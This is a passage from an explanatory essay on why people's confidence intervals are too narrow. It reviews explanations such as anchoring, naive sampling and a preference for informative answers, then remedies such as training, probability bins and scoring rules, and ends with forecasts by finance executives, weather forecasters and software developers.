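When someone brings up the possibility that they're wrong, people therefore have some sense of it, but they don't know how to use it. This explanation fits the evidence better than pure neglect, in which people simply forget that they could be wrong. However, these were online participants answering for small bonuses, and experts who work with risk might do better.

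### Starting from a best guess

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1974 that people set bounds by starting from their best guess and moving outwards. If they stay too close to that starting number, a tendency called anchoring, their intervals will be too narrow. Anchoring could also explain why the requested confidence level makes so little difference, if people stop at the first value that seems possible.

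Tversky and Kahneman tested the anchoring explanation with 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought the true answer had only a 10% chance of lying beyond, but it lay beyond them 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and gave the odds that the true answer lay on one side of them. If both groups had the same beliefs, the odds should have been nine to one, but they were typically three to one. Tversky and Kahneman thought the second group had started from even odds, or from the value they were shown, and hadn't adjusted far enough. However, the result resembles the later finding on interval production and evaluation, which naive sampling can explain without anchoring.

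A more direct test is to ask some people for their best guess first. If a guess pulls the bounds towards it, stating one should produce narrower intervals. The evidence is mixed, and much of it goes against the theory. Block and Harper reported in 1991 that people who wrote down a best guess gave better-calibrated intervals than people who didn't. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, found hardly any difference. When one group of students gave 95% intervals directly, 43% of the intervals contained the answer, compared with 45% for a group who gave a best guess and then a "plus or minus" error. The widths were also similar.

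The anchoring theory could still be right despite these results if everyone silently makes a guess, whether or not the researcher asks for one. The theory would then be harder to test, because the group meant to have no anchor would have one anyway. Anchoring also doesn't explain why, in one of Teigen and Jørgensen's experiments, people who set only one bound put it further out than people who set both, since both groups could have started from the same guess.

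### Preferring an informative answer

Yaniv and Foster argue that people who give estimates have to balance accuracy against informativeness, and that listeners often prefer an answer that is narrow and slightly wrong. In one of their earlier studies, participants compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Although they knew the correct number was 159, 90% of them thought the first estimate was better.

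In Yaniv and Foster's model, listeners judge an error relative to the precision of the claim. If the true value is 159, the midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" are off by similar amounts. But the error is about one and a half times the width of the first interval and 14 times the width of the second, so the second looks much worse. Estimators also have an immediate reason to be informative, because a listener can see at once that an interval is narrow but may not learn for a long time whether it was right.

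This suggests that people asked for a 95% interval may give the same sort of range they would give a friend. To test this, Yaniv and Foster put 42 general knowledge questions to three groups of students. The group that gave 95% intervals, mentioned above, had coverage of 43%. Another group answered as if a friend had asked, choosing a unit such as a decade or a century and marking one interval of that size. Their coverage was 55%, or 46% excluding answers that covered the whole scale. The 95% intervals were not significantly wider than the conversational ones.

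The intervals were still useful because their widths indicated how accurate a student was likely to be. In the group that gave 95% intervals, the correlation between a student's interval widths and the size of her errors averaged 0.76. When she gave a narrow interval, her estimate was likely to be close to the answer, even if the interval didn't contain it.

Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much each student would have to widen her 95% intervals for them to contain 95% of the answers. The typical factor was 17, and the lowest for any student was five. If the errors had followed a bell curve, going from 43% to 95% coverage would have required intervals only about three and a half times as wide. The factor was so much larger because students were sometimes wildly wrong. In 5.5% of cases, the correct answer was more than ten interval widths from the interval's midpoint. A 95% interval has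 to cover all but the largest 5% of errors, so someone who judges her uncertainty by her typical mistakes will make her intervals far too narrow.

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern go further and argue that such intervals may be sensible guesses. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe or Don" is the safer prediction, but "Joe" is more informative because it rules out two candidates instead of one. In their theory, the value of a guess is the probability that it is right multiplied by *J* raised to the power of the share of possible answers it rules out. *J* measures how much the person cares about being informative. "Joe" scores 0.45 × *J*^(2/3) and "Joe or Don" scores 0.80 × *J*^(1/3), so "Joe" is the better guess when *J* is above about 5.6.

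The same formula applies to intervals. If there are ten possible ranges for the population of the United Kingdom and *J* is 4, adding one more range to a guess divides the second factor by 4^0.1, or about 1.15, so the range is worth adding only if it raises the probability of being right by at least 15% of its current value. Someone who is already 88% sure has no reason to widen her guess, because even certainty would raise the probability by less than that. When Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs who guessed this way, the intervals became too narrow once *J* reached 3 or 4, which is lower than the value needed to predict "Joe".

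This theory explains all three odd details. People give intervals of similar width at every confidence level because they treat the question as a request for a guess and pay little attention to the unfamiliar percentage. They doubt their intervals afterwards because "six out of ten" is as informative an answer as "nine out of ten" when someone asks how many were right. When a researcher asks for each bound separately, a lower bound of 50 million is as specific as one of 60 million, so the wish to be informative no longer leads people to narrow the interval. If people give the same ordinary range whatever the request, they should also be underconfident when asked for very low levels of confidence. Dorst says Moore has heard of unpublished studies in which 20% intervals were too wide.

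Readers of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that informativeness in daily life doesn't excuse a wrong answer to a clear question. People don't need 90% ranges to arrange dinner, but a participant should widen her range when a researcher asks for 90%. Another reader said narrow intervals would be irrational if the participants understood the request and had money at stake. Dorst replied that few studies offer suitable rewards, and he wasn't sure that a suitable reward exists for intervals. Rewards based on the interval score would be suitable. He also argued that a good habit may not be worth suppressing for a small payment.

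Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, gives a separate reason for caution about calling people irrational. In one example, someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and will toss it ten times. It is rational to be 60% confident of heads on each toss, but the ten tosses will come up all heads or all tails, so this confidence is bound to be miscalibrated. Dorst suggests that the argument carries over to interval tests, and it clearly applies when a single misunderstanding makes many answers wrong. It is a less convincing defence when the questions are chosen at random, as in the experiments by Klayman and colleagues.

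A preference for informative answers also can't explain overconfidence that appears when nobody asks for an interval. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore tested for this by penalizing errors in one direction more than the other and measuring how far participants moved their estimates to the safer side. For example, if overestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size, the best answer is one's 10% quantile. The more uncertain someone is, the further below her best guess she should aim. Participants moved their estimates less than their actual knowledge justified. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the most confident people adjusted the least.

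The sliders used by Soll and colleagues didn't reward narrow answers either, and participants were still about ten points overconfident. The students who evaluated other people's intervals in 2003 were similarly overconfident. These tasks are too different from interval production for an exact comparison, but the shortfall there is often 40 points or more at 90%. The results suggest that much of that shortfall comes from how people answer a request for an interval, and a smaller part from people actually being too certain.

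### Distributions that are too wide

Most of these theories assume that people act as if the possible values were closer together than they are. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, found the opposite when they asked about chance events with known probabilities. One of their devices was a quincunx, also called a Galton board, in which a ball falls through rows of pegs and lands in one of several bins at the bottom, usually near the middle. Participants estimated the probability of each bin, and on average they overestimated the outer bins and underestimated the middle ones, so their distributions were too wide. They also found that this excess width shrank with experience, and when the researchers presented the uncertainty as incomplete knowledge instead of chance.

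In a 1985 study by Nisbett and Kunda, students estimated how a hundred of their peers would answer questions about attitudes and habits. Their estimated answers were spread about 10% more widely than the real ones.

These findings rule out the simple theory that people always underestimate variety, but the confidence intervals in the chance experiments were still too narrow. Soll and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that a judge who isn't sure where the middle of a distribution lies needs a wider distribution than the true one. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and her estimate of the middle is typically off by the same amount. The right standard deviation for her forecast is then the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If she uses 1.2, her distribution is 20% wider than the true one, but her 90% intervals will contain only about 84% of outcomes.

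On familiar topics such as commuting and incomes, Soll and colleagues found that people's distributions were slightly narrower than the real ones on average, with large differences between topics. This is a problem for a literal version of naive sampling. Someone who recalled four commuters and gave each range of times its share of those four would leave at least half of eight ranges with no probability. On the scale from 0 to 1, that answer would score at least 0.57, but participants averaged 0.44. The theory could explain this only if people recall new cases for each range or smooth out the gaps between the cases they recall.

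### Which explanations predict resistance to correction

Naive sampling predicts that studying a subject will do little for people's intervals, because working memory still limits how many cases they can use at once. A warning to be less confident wouldn't enlarge the sample either, although people could respond by widening their intervals somewhat. Asking people to evaluate a given interval should help much more, since they can do that reasonably well with the same few memories.

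The experiments by Soll and colleagues imply that reminding people how much they don't know will also have little effect. Participants already had some sense of what they didn't know, but they lacked the rule that ignorance should widen a distribution. In principle someone could teach them that rule, but Soll and colleagues doubt that people will discover it for themselves, because they seldom get feedback in everyday life that is explicit, prompt and plentiful enough.

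The problem looks easier to fix under the other theories. People who make random errors could offset them by widening every interval a little, and people who stay too close to a best guess could start from extreme values instead. If people narrow their intervals to be informative, a reward they understand should change their answers, but they would probably go back to narrow ones when talking to someone who prefers them.

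## Experiments that try to correct people's intervals

Researchers have raised coverage a great deal by computing intervals from people's answers to other questions, although psychologists often describe overprecision as resistant to correction. It is less clear whether people can learn to set good bounds themselves, because few experiments have given them much practice.

### Feedback and training

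In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa tried to train their Harvard students as well as test them. The students answered one set of questions, saw how often the true values had fallen outside their bounds, and then answered another set. Their new intervals were still too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges wouldn't be enough, because the size of the error varied so much between questions and between people.

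Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, had more success. Their participants looked at time series (sequences of values such as monthly sales figures) and gave ranges meant to contain a later value with a given probability. They were overconfident at first, but after feedback they did significantly better on new series. They seem to have learned to judge how much random variation each series contained, and did not simply give enormous ranges.

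This kind of task may be unusually easy to learn, because the past ups and downs of a series give a clue to how wide the range should be, while a question about hot air balloons gives none. But Brown's participants in 1973 also had past data, and their intervals were far too narrow, so the data alone are not enough to correct the fault.

*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports the most thorough test of training. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course that lasts three to four hours. They answered about 100 interval questions, spread over six tests, and the same number of true-or-false questions. After each test they saw the right answers and how their score compared with the goal.

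The course also taught them to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them, to assume that an answer was wrong and explain why, and to check each bound against an imaginary bet. An analyst chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value lies on the expected side of her bound and spinning a wheel with a 95% chance of the same prize. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 95% sure of the bound and should move it outwards.

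The analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 large urban areas about a week before the course and typically a day after it. Kelly and Mandel's reported averages imply coverage between 36% and 48% before the course and between 64% and 76% afterwards, a gain of at least 16 percentage points. The course used general knowledge questions on many subjects, so the analysts applied what they learned to a topic they had not specifically practised.

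On true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and even more underconfident afterwards. Those who improved most on intervals were no more likely than others to improve on true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general rather than better at recognizing how much they knew.

After the course, analysts' intervals were also slightly less likely to contain the population of an urban area they knew well than that of one they knew little about. Kelly and Mandel suggest that the analysts narrowed their intervals for familiar places more than their extra knowledge justified.

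A general loss of confidence is still an improvement for someone whose intervals are much too narrow. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from taking a similar test twice. The second test also came too soon after the course to show much about whether the gain lasted.

### Spreading probability over bins

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, raised coverage without any training. They divided all the possible values into ranges, or bins, and asked people for the probability that the answer lay in each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. They then calculated a 90% interval from these probabilities instead of asking people for its bounds.

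Suppose a participant is asked when a certain American president first won election. She gives 40% to the 1970s, 30% to the 1960s, 15% to the 1980s, 10% to the 1950s and 5% to the 1990s. The calculation starts with the most probable decade, the 1970s, and adds the 1960s and the 1980s to reach 85%. It then adds the second half of the 1950s to reach 90%. Her 90% interval therefore runs from 1955 to 1989, although she never chose those bounds.

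Haran compared these intervals with ones that people gave directly:

| Question | Participants | Coverage of direct 90% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| When 16 presidents first won election | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The experiment on presidents is the most informative. In the other two, each participant judged the temperature on only one day, and the actual temperatures in each experiment spanned less than ten degrees, so a whole group could easily be right or wrong together. The 16 election years were spread across the twentieth century. Everyone also knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, so participants learned nothing extra about the possible range from the bins.

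Coverage rose because the intervals from bins were twice as wide, averaging 36 years instead of 18. Their midpoints were no closer to the true years. The interval score can be used to judge whether the extra width was worthwhile. It adds 18 penalty points per question for the 18 extra years of width, and 20 points for each year by which an interval misses. The bins prevented a miss on about 23% of the questions, so they would give the better average score if those misses would have averaged more than about four years. That seems likely, since people often had little idea when a president took office.

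A drawback of the method is that the researcher's choice of bins affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, some participants had ten main bins and others had twenty. Those with twenty gave some probability to 6.4 bins on average, compared with 4.2 for those with ten. Because this was less than twice as many, their intervals came out narrower. Coverage was better than for direct intervals with either set of bins, but a researcher can make the intervals wider or narrower by choosing different bins, without changing what people believe.

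#### Whether the improvement carries over

Haran also tested whether people who had used bins gave better intervals when they later set their own bounds. Participants who had already used bins for eight presidents gave direct intervals averaging 21 years for the other eight, compared with 16 years for participants who had not yet used bins. The difference was statistically significant, but 21 years is much closer to 16 than to the 36 years that the bins produced.

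In three further experiments, Haran flashed 100 numbers on a screen and asked people for a range that included exactly 90 of them. This let him measure how far each range was too narrow without averaging over many questions. In one experiment, people who had first done a bin task gave ranges that included more of the numbers, even when the bin task had used a completely different set.

In the other two experiments, this benefit appeared when the numbers in the bin task were bunched in the middle of the range, but not when they were spread evenly. It also appeared when people had seen those numbers for two seconds, but not for half a second or eight seconds. Haran's explanation is that bins improve later judgments by creating doubt, which happens only when people know enough to have an opinion but not enough to be sure of it. Even under the best conditions, people's later ranges included only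 78% of the numbers instead of 90%.

This effect appears inconsistently, so it may not be reliable. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, ran what they considered a cleaner test of the carry-over from bins to direct intervals and could not replicate the effect.

### Why bins can also make people more confident

Hu and Simmons had a more basic objection to the bin method. They suspected that people put a little probability in bins they consider impossible because they think they are supposed to. This could make the calculated intervals much wider without changing what people believe.

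A small amount of probability is enough to do this. Suppose someone estimates what percentage of people prefer pizza to pasta, using ten bins that are each ten points wide. She gives 60% to one bin and 20% to each of its neighbours, so her 90% interval is 25 points wide. Now suppose she feels obliged to put 2% in each of the other seven bins, and reduces her three main probabilities in proportion. Those three bins now total 86%, so her 90% interval must also include two of the 2% bins, which makes it 50 points wide.

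In two of their studies, Hu and Simmons had some participants tick the ranges that might contain the answer and then assign probabilities to the ranges. More than 60% of them gave some probability to a range they had just left unticked. Some may have changed their minds between the two pages, but we would expect this result if people give token probabilities to ranges they don't believe contain the answer.

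Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in a way that didn't depend on the bins. In ten preregistered studies, participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Each participant gave a best guess. Some also filled in bins, and everyone then answered the same questions about how confident they were. In one study, fans guessed how many points an American football team would score and estimated the chance that they were within five points. Their average estimate was 60%, but only 38% of the guesses were that close.

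Nine of the studies included a group that gave only a best guess. In eight of them, the people who filled in bins gave a higher average probability of being right or nearly right than this group did, by about two to five percentage points. Five of these increases were statistically significant. In the ninth study, the bins had no clear effect. Participants were already overconfident in every condition, so the increases made their calibration worse. Whether people filled in the bins before or after giving their best guess made little difference.

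Confidence rose when people assigned probabilities to the ranges. Thinking about all the possible outcomes did not seem to be the cause, because people who only ticked the possible ranges were about as confident as people who did neither task. Most participants put more than half of their probability in the three ranges closest to their guess, and Hu and Simmons think that doing so reinforced what participants already believed.

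These results are compatible with Haran's because Haran measured how far apart the outer bounds were, while Hu and Simmons measured how much probability people put close to their best guess. Someone can put too much probability near their guess and still spread the rest thinly over a wide range. Hu and Simmons found this pattern in their own data. In most of the studies where they could compare the two, the 90% intervals from bins were wider than the ones people gave directly.

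Whether to use bins therefore depends on the purpose. A builder who wants an upper limit on costs can use the wider interval, even if the person who filled in the bins is just as sure of her best guess. But if the aim is to make her more cautious about betting on that guess, bins are likely to do slightly more harm than good. However, Hu and Simmons tested members of the public online, and the effect shrank as people made more predictions, so it could be smaller among experts who use bins regularly.

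They also question whether interval width is a good measure of confidence. In the football study, participants could bet a 20-cent bonus on their best guess being within five points of the correct answer. Those who rated themselves more confident were more willing to bet, with a correlation of 0.28. The width of their 90% intervals hardly predicted willingness to bet, with correlations of −0.05 for direct intervals and −0.11 for intervals from bins. This is a reason not to treat a narrow interval as proof of strong conviction. But the bet concerned only a small region around the best guess, so it is weak evidence of whether people had considered the extreme outcomes that a 90% interval is meant to account for.

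### Asking for a probability instead of bounds

A simpler alternative to bins is to show people a single interval and ask how likely it is to contain the answer. In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), participants were overconfident when they produced intervals, but the bias almost disappeared when they estimated the probability that the same intervals contained the answer. Naive sampling predicts this, because a small sample gives a fair estimate of a probability but a range that is too narrow.

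To turn these estimates into an interval with a chosen target probability, Winman and colleagues showed people a series of intervals. If someone's estimate for an interval was below the target, the next interval was wider, and if it was above, the next was narrower. This continued until the estimate matched the target. According to Haran, the improvement was limited to this procedure, and people were as overprecise as before when they went back to producing intervals in the usual way.

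Letting people choose both the range and their level of confidence doesn't remove the bias. In three experiments in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, 550 participants gave the lowest and highest plausible values for a percentage, then said how sure they were that the truth lay between them. Their average confidence was around 74%. The researchers then rescaled every interval to 80% confidence. For someone who was 64% sure, for example, they multiplied the distance from her best estimate to each bound by 80/64, or 1.25. The rescaled intervals contained the answer only 62% to 67% of the time.

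The rescaling is slightly unfair to the participants. On a bell curve, an 80% interval is about 14% wider than a 74% interval, but the rescaling widens it by only 8%. That would lower a perfectly calibrated person's coverage by only two or three percentage points, whereas the actual shortfall was 13 to 18 points.

These experiments mainly tested whether people should give their best estimate before or after their bounds. Some standard procedures for consulting experts put the bounds first, partly to stop people from anchoring on a best estimate. The order did not significantly affect the intervals' width or coverage, or people's confidence in them.

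### Asking people to think again

Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision in the elicitation*, ran two experiments with general knowledge questions to test several common ways that professional analysts challenge experts' first answers. Some participants considered hypothetical bets on their estimates, and others looked for reasons why the estimates might be wrong. Neither exercise did much to reduce overprecision.

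Ferretti and colleagues had better results when they widened the range automatically. They multiplied each participant's initial range by a fixed factor, showed them the wider range and asked for their estimates again. Participants still chose the final values, but they did so while looking at more extreme possibilities than they had thought of. This agrees with the idea that people who stay too close to their first thoughts should start from further out.

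The analysts' course included an imaginary bet and an exercise in explaining one's errors, which resemble the two techniques that did little in these experiments. Its benefits may therefore have come mostly from the repeated feedback and the advice to start with very wide ranges. Kelly and Mandel tested the course only as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of its parts.

Asking people for more guesses can make them more confident in their first one. In two of Hu and Simmons's studies, participants who gave their best, second-best and third-best guesses rated themselves more confident in their best guess than participants who gave only one. Hu and Simmons had expected the extra guesses to remind people that many outcomes were possible.

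### Paying people by a proper score

If people narrow their intervals to be informative, or because they don't try very hard, they should give wider ones when suitably rewarded, though the reward must also penalize unnecessary width. Krawczyk (2011), in *Overconfident for real?*, designed such payments. Like the interval score, they combined asymmetric penalties so that participants would do best by giving the appropriate quantiles of their beliefs as bounds. Participants offered these payments gave wider intervals.

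Krawczyk's result is evidence that at least some of the narrowness in ordinary experiments comes from how people choose to answer. He describes his study as one of very few that have tried to reward correct intervals, so the evidence is thin. Wider intervals are not necessarily better, as the absurdly wide ranges in Prims and Moore's prize study showed.

In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore penalized errors more heavily in one direction, which amounts to scoring one of an interval's two bounds. Participants still didn't move their estimates far enough towards the safer side, so penalties may not fully correct overconfidence.

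A proper score gives people a reason to report what they believe. If their beliefs are too certain, their intervals will be too narrow even if they respond perfectly to the score. They can correct this only if they see their scores over many questions and work out what those scores imply about their beliefs.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) discusses scores that forecasters see after each prediction to help them improve the next one. It proposes two rules for intervals, "Distance" and "Order of magnitude", with properties that seemed desirable after tests with users. A training rule has to make sense to the forecaster, and a formula that multiplies every miss by 20 may be confusing.

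### Widening or combining intervals afterwards

Researchers can also correct people's intervals afterwards, without trying to change their judgments. If a person's 90% intervals contain the answer half the time, and her errors follow a bell curve, making each interval about 2.4 times as wide would bring her coverage to 90%. The researcher should apply this multiplier to her first, unconsidered intervals. If she already knows that people's intervals are too narrow, she may have widened hers, and the multiplier would then correct them a second time.

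The right multiplier varies, which weakens this approach. In Soll and Klayman's second experiment, coverage differed so much between subject areas that a multiplier large enough for the worst area would make intervals in the best ones far too wide. Occasional very large misses, like those in Yaniv and Foster's experiment, can also make the required multiplier far larger than a bell curve implies.

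Another approach is to combine several people's intervals, which is the subject of *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*. The simplest method is to average the lower bounds and average the upper bounds. The result is only as wide as the average individual interval, but its midpoint is usually closer to the truth because some individual errors cancel.

Suppose each judge gives 90% intervals that are 35 years wide, and the errors in their midpoints follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 20 years. One judge's intervals will contain the true date 62% of the time. If four judges make independent errors, the standard deviation of their average midpoint falls to 10 years, and the averaged interval will contain the date 92% of the time. But real judges share many misconceptions, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, coverage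 rises only to 73%.

This works without any individual judge becoming less certain. The same is true of multipliers, and largely true of bins and of Winman and colleagues' procedure, since people who used them seldom gave much better intervals on their own afterwards. These methods help anyone who needs a good interval, but they offer little evidence that people can learn to produce one.

### How much practice people have had

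The best evidence that people can learn to give better intervals comes from Bolger and Önkal-Atay's forecasters and the intelligence analysts. Both groups improved on new questions after receiving feedback. Alpert and Raiffa's students made disappointing progress, but they had only one round of feedback between their two sets of questions. In most of the other experiments, people tried a new question format or a single exercise for a few minutes and didn't find out how well their intervals had done.

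A short test gives people only a rough idea of how far off their calibration is. The analysts learned in their course that calibrated people typically get 17 to 19 out of 20 intervals right. Someone whose true coverage is 50% would score 17 or more only about once in 800 tests, so she will quickly learn that her intervals are too narrow. But if her true coverage were 75%, she would score 17 or more about 23% of the time and could easily conclude that she had nothing left to correct. This may help explain why the analysts improved so much but still fell short of 90%.

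A count of hits also ignores the size of each miss. The interval score includes this, but Krawczyk used such a score to set payments, and the analysts trained on hits. A stronger test would show people this kind of score after each of several hundred questions, then ask them months later for ordinary intervals on a new subject.

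## Forecasts by professionals with and without regular feedback

Some professionals make similar forecasts for years and see how they turn out, which gives them far more practice than people get in an experiment. If experience corrects narrow intervals, theirs should be about the right width. Weather forecasters' intervals are close to the right width, but finance executives' intervals are no better than those of students in the laboratory.

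### Finance executives and the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, researchers at Duke University surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. The executives predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each gave a best estimate and an 80% interval, bounded by a return that the index had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a return that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

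Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed 13,346 of these intervals in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) and found that 36.3% contained the actual return. When Soll and Klayman's students set the bounds of their 80% intervals separately, 57% of the intervals contained the correct answer. The executives did considerably worse, though the subject was much closer to their work.

The average interval ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. On a bell curve, an interval about a third as wide as it should be contains roughly 34% of outcomes, which is close to the share of actual returns that fell inside the forecast intervals. An unlucky decade is therefore not needed to explain the low coverage.

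The executives' best estimates had no significant relation to later returns, so they showed no forecasting skill that would justify intervals narrower than history suggests. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow intervals. In one survey, the researchers asked how many years $1 would take to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. Just over half of the executives came within a year of the right answer, 20. The size of their errors had no significant relation to the width of their intervals.

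The financial crisis made coverage worse, but it wasn't the main cause of the low coverage. Over the whole decade, the return was above the upper bound about as often as it was below the lower one (33% and 31% of forecasts). In the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, coverage was only 59%. Ben-David and colleagues also split the surveys at the median of the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. Coverage was 51% when the VIX was below its median and 23% when it was above. In uncertain times executives moved their lower bounds down, but not nearly far enough.

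#### What executives did after a miss

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and tracked individual executives across 14,800 forecasts. Their intervals contained the actual outcome 31.5% of the time over the whole period and 24.0% of the time from the third quarter of 2011 onwards, so executives as a group were not improving.

For 4,643 of the forecasts, Boutros and colleagues also had the same executive's interval from a year later. Executives whose intervals had missed the return widened the next one by about 2.0 points, or 16%, from an average of 12.3 points. Those whose intervals had contained the return narrowed the next one by about 5.6 points.

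Executives also widened their intervals less after a miss as they gained practice. The increase was about 3.0 points at an executive's first response and close to zero by the ninth. If it shrank steadily, someone who began with a 12.3-point interval and missed every time would end up at around 26 points, far short of the roughly 41 points that past returns imply. Executives with the narrowest intervals had the most to correct but widened them least. Those whose first four intervals averaged under 10 points added 0.3 points after a later miss, while those who had averaged over 20 points added 7.4.

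Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence. An executive who is very sure that the market varies little will treat a surprising return mostly as bad luck, so one miss hardly changes her next interval. The model fits the pattern, but executives may learn even less than they appear to. If the width of an executive's intervals varies at random from year to year, her unusually narrow intervals are the most likely to miss, and the next one will probably be wider even if she has learned nothing.

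### Weather forecasters and tomorrow's temperature

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler ran two experiments with experienced forecasters at the US National Weather Service. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974) reports the first, in Denver, and *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (1975) adds the second, in Milwaukee. Whenever the forecasters were on public forecasting duty, they also gave intervals for high and low temperatures 12 to 36 hours ahead.

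Two forecasters in Denver and three in Milwaukee built their temperature intervals by repeated halving. A forecaster first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to be above or below. She then split the range below it into two equally likely parts and split the lower part again. She did the same with the range above it, this time splitting the higher part again. This gave her a 50% interval and a 75% interval, and she only had to judge even odds.

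| Office | Forecasts | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 75% intervals | Average widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 132 | 45.5% | 73.5% | 6.2°F and 11.7°F |
| Milwaukee | 432 | 53.9% | 79.4% | 5.9°F and 10.1°F |

Across both offices, coverage was about 52% for the 50% intervals and 78% for the 75% intervals. Alpert and Raiffa's students, who also gave 25% and 75% quantiles, had only 33% coverage for their 50% intervals. The forecasters' intervals were less than half as wide as intervals calculated from the previous five years' temperatures for the same month, so they did not achieve their coverage by giving very wide ranges.

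Unlike many laboratory participants, the forecasters also distinguished between the two confidence levels. On a bell curve, a 75% interval is about 1.7 times as wide as a 50% interval. The forecasters' 75% intervals were 1.9 times as wide as their 50% intervals in Denver and 1.7 times as wide in Milwaukee.

A few details make the result slightly less impressive. Murphy and Winkler counted a temperature equal to one of the bounds as a hit, which can add several points to coverage when everyone works in whole degrees. In Denver, the intervals for 24 hours ahead contained only 39% and 67% of the temperatures and were barely wider than those for 12 hours ahead, though with only 66 such forecasts this could be chance. None of the forecasters gave 90% intervals, the level at which laboratory participants do worst.

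#### The same job with a different question

The other four forecasters, two in each office, gave a middle estimate and then stated the probability that the temperature would fall within a range 5 degrees wide around it, and within one 9 degrees wide. They were overconfident. In Denver they gave average probabilities of 60% and 80%, but the ranges contained 46% and 66% of the temperatures. In Milwaukee they gave 47% and 72%, and the ranges contained 40% and 66%.

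This reverses the usual laboratory result, in which people do better at evaluating intervals than at producing them. Two people per office answered this question, so personal differences could explain the reversal. But these forecasters worked in the same offices as the others and saw the same temperatures the next day, so regular feedback was not enough to make their probabilities accurate.

#### Where the skill came from

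Murphy and Winkler found no sign that forecasters improved during the experiments. The first half of each person's forecasts did not differ from the second half in any large, systematic way. More experience didn't seem to help either. Forecasters averaged 26 years in the job in Denver and 10.5 in Milwaukee, but the one who seemed to do best had only a year and a half.

The forecasters who built intervals were therefore good at it from the beginning, even though their job had never required them to attach probabilities to temperature ranges. The Weather Service published temperatures as single numbers or informal ranges, but it had published probabilities of rain since 1965, and the forecasters had on average more than five years' experience of giving them. They also saw every day how far off their temperature forecasts were. The width of a 50% interval depends on the size of a typical error,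 so someone who sees her errors daily should have a good idea of how wide to make it.

Boutros and colleagues note that Murphy and Winkler, in a 1977 paper, attributed weather forecasters' good calibration to frequent feedback. That explanation is plausible, but the two earlier experiments can't confirm it, because any learning had happened before they began.

### Software developers and their own work

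Software project leaders often estimate the minimum and maximum work a project will need. *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, by Gruschke and Jørgensen, summarises earlier studies in which 90% intervals of this kind typically contained the actual work only 60% to 70% of the time.

Many developers have little chance to learn from such misses. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations and found that about 30% had used ranges for individual activities. Only three had recorded the actual work in categories that matched the estimates, and the researchers still had to split and combine some of those records. In most of these projects, nobody could have checked how often the ranges were right.

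Gruschke and Jørgensen tested whether developers would improve without this obstacle. They hired five student programmers and ten professionals to do a series of small programming tasks. Before each task, the developers estimated how long it would take and gave the probability that the actual time would fall within certain ranges, such as 90% to 110% of the estimate. Immediately after each task, they learned how far off they had been. Most were overconfident at first and remained so. Improvement seemed to require an explicit method for judging uncertainty instead of intuition, but using such a method didn't guarantee improvement.

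There were at most 18 tasks, so a developer's hits and misses gave her only a rough idea of how far off her calibration was. The intelligence analysts' scores on 20 questions were similarly rough. Still, the developers' feedback was quicker and easier to interpret than almost any they would get on a large project.

Developers may also pay little attention to the confidence level, as participants did in Teigen and Jørgensen's work. If so, a record of hits and misses would mean little to them. *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* reports the same tendency in an experiment in which one group was asked for 98% intervals and another for 80% intervals.

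### How much feedback explains

The three groups differed in how soon, how often and on what kind of question they could learn from their errors:

| | Finance executives | Weather forecasters | Developers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | One year | 12 to 36 hours | Until the task was finished |
| Forecasts per person | At most one per quarter | 60 to 171 within ten months | Up to 18 |
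| Similarity of the questions | Same index, but its volatility changes | High and low temperatures in one city | Similar small programs |

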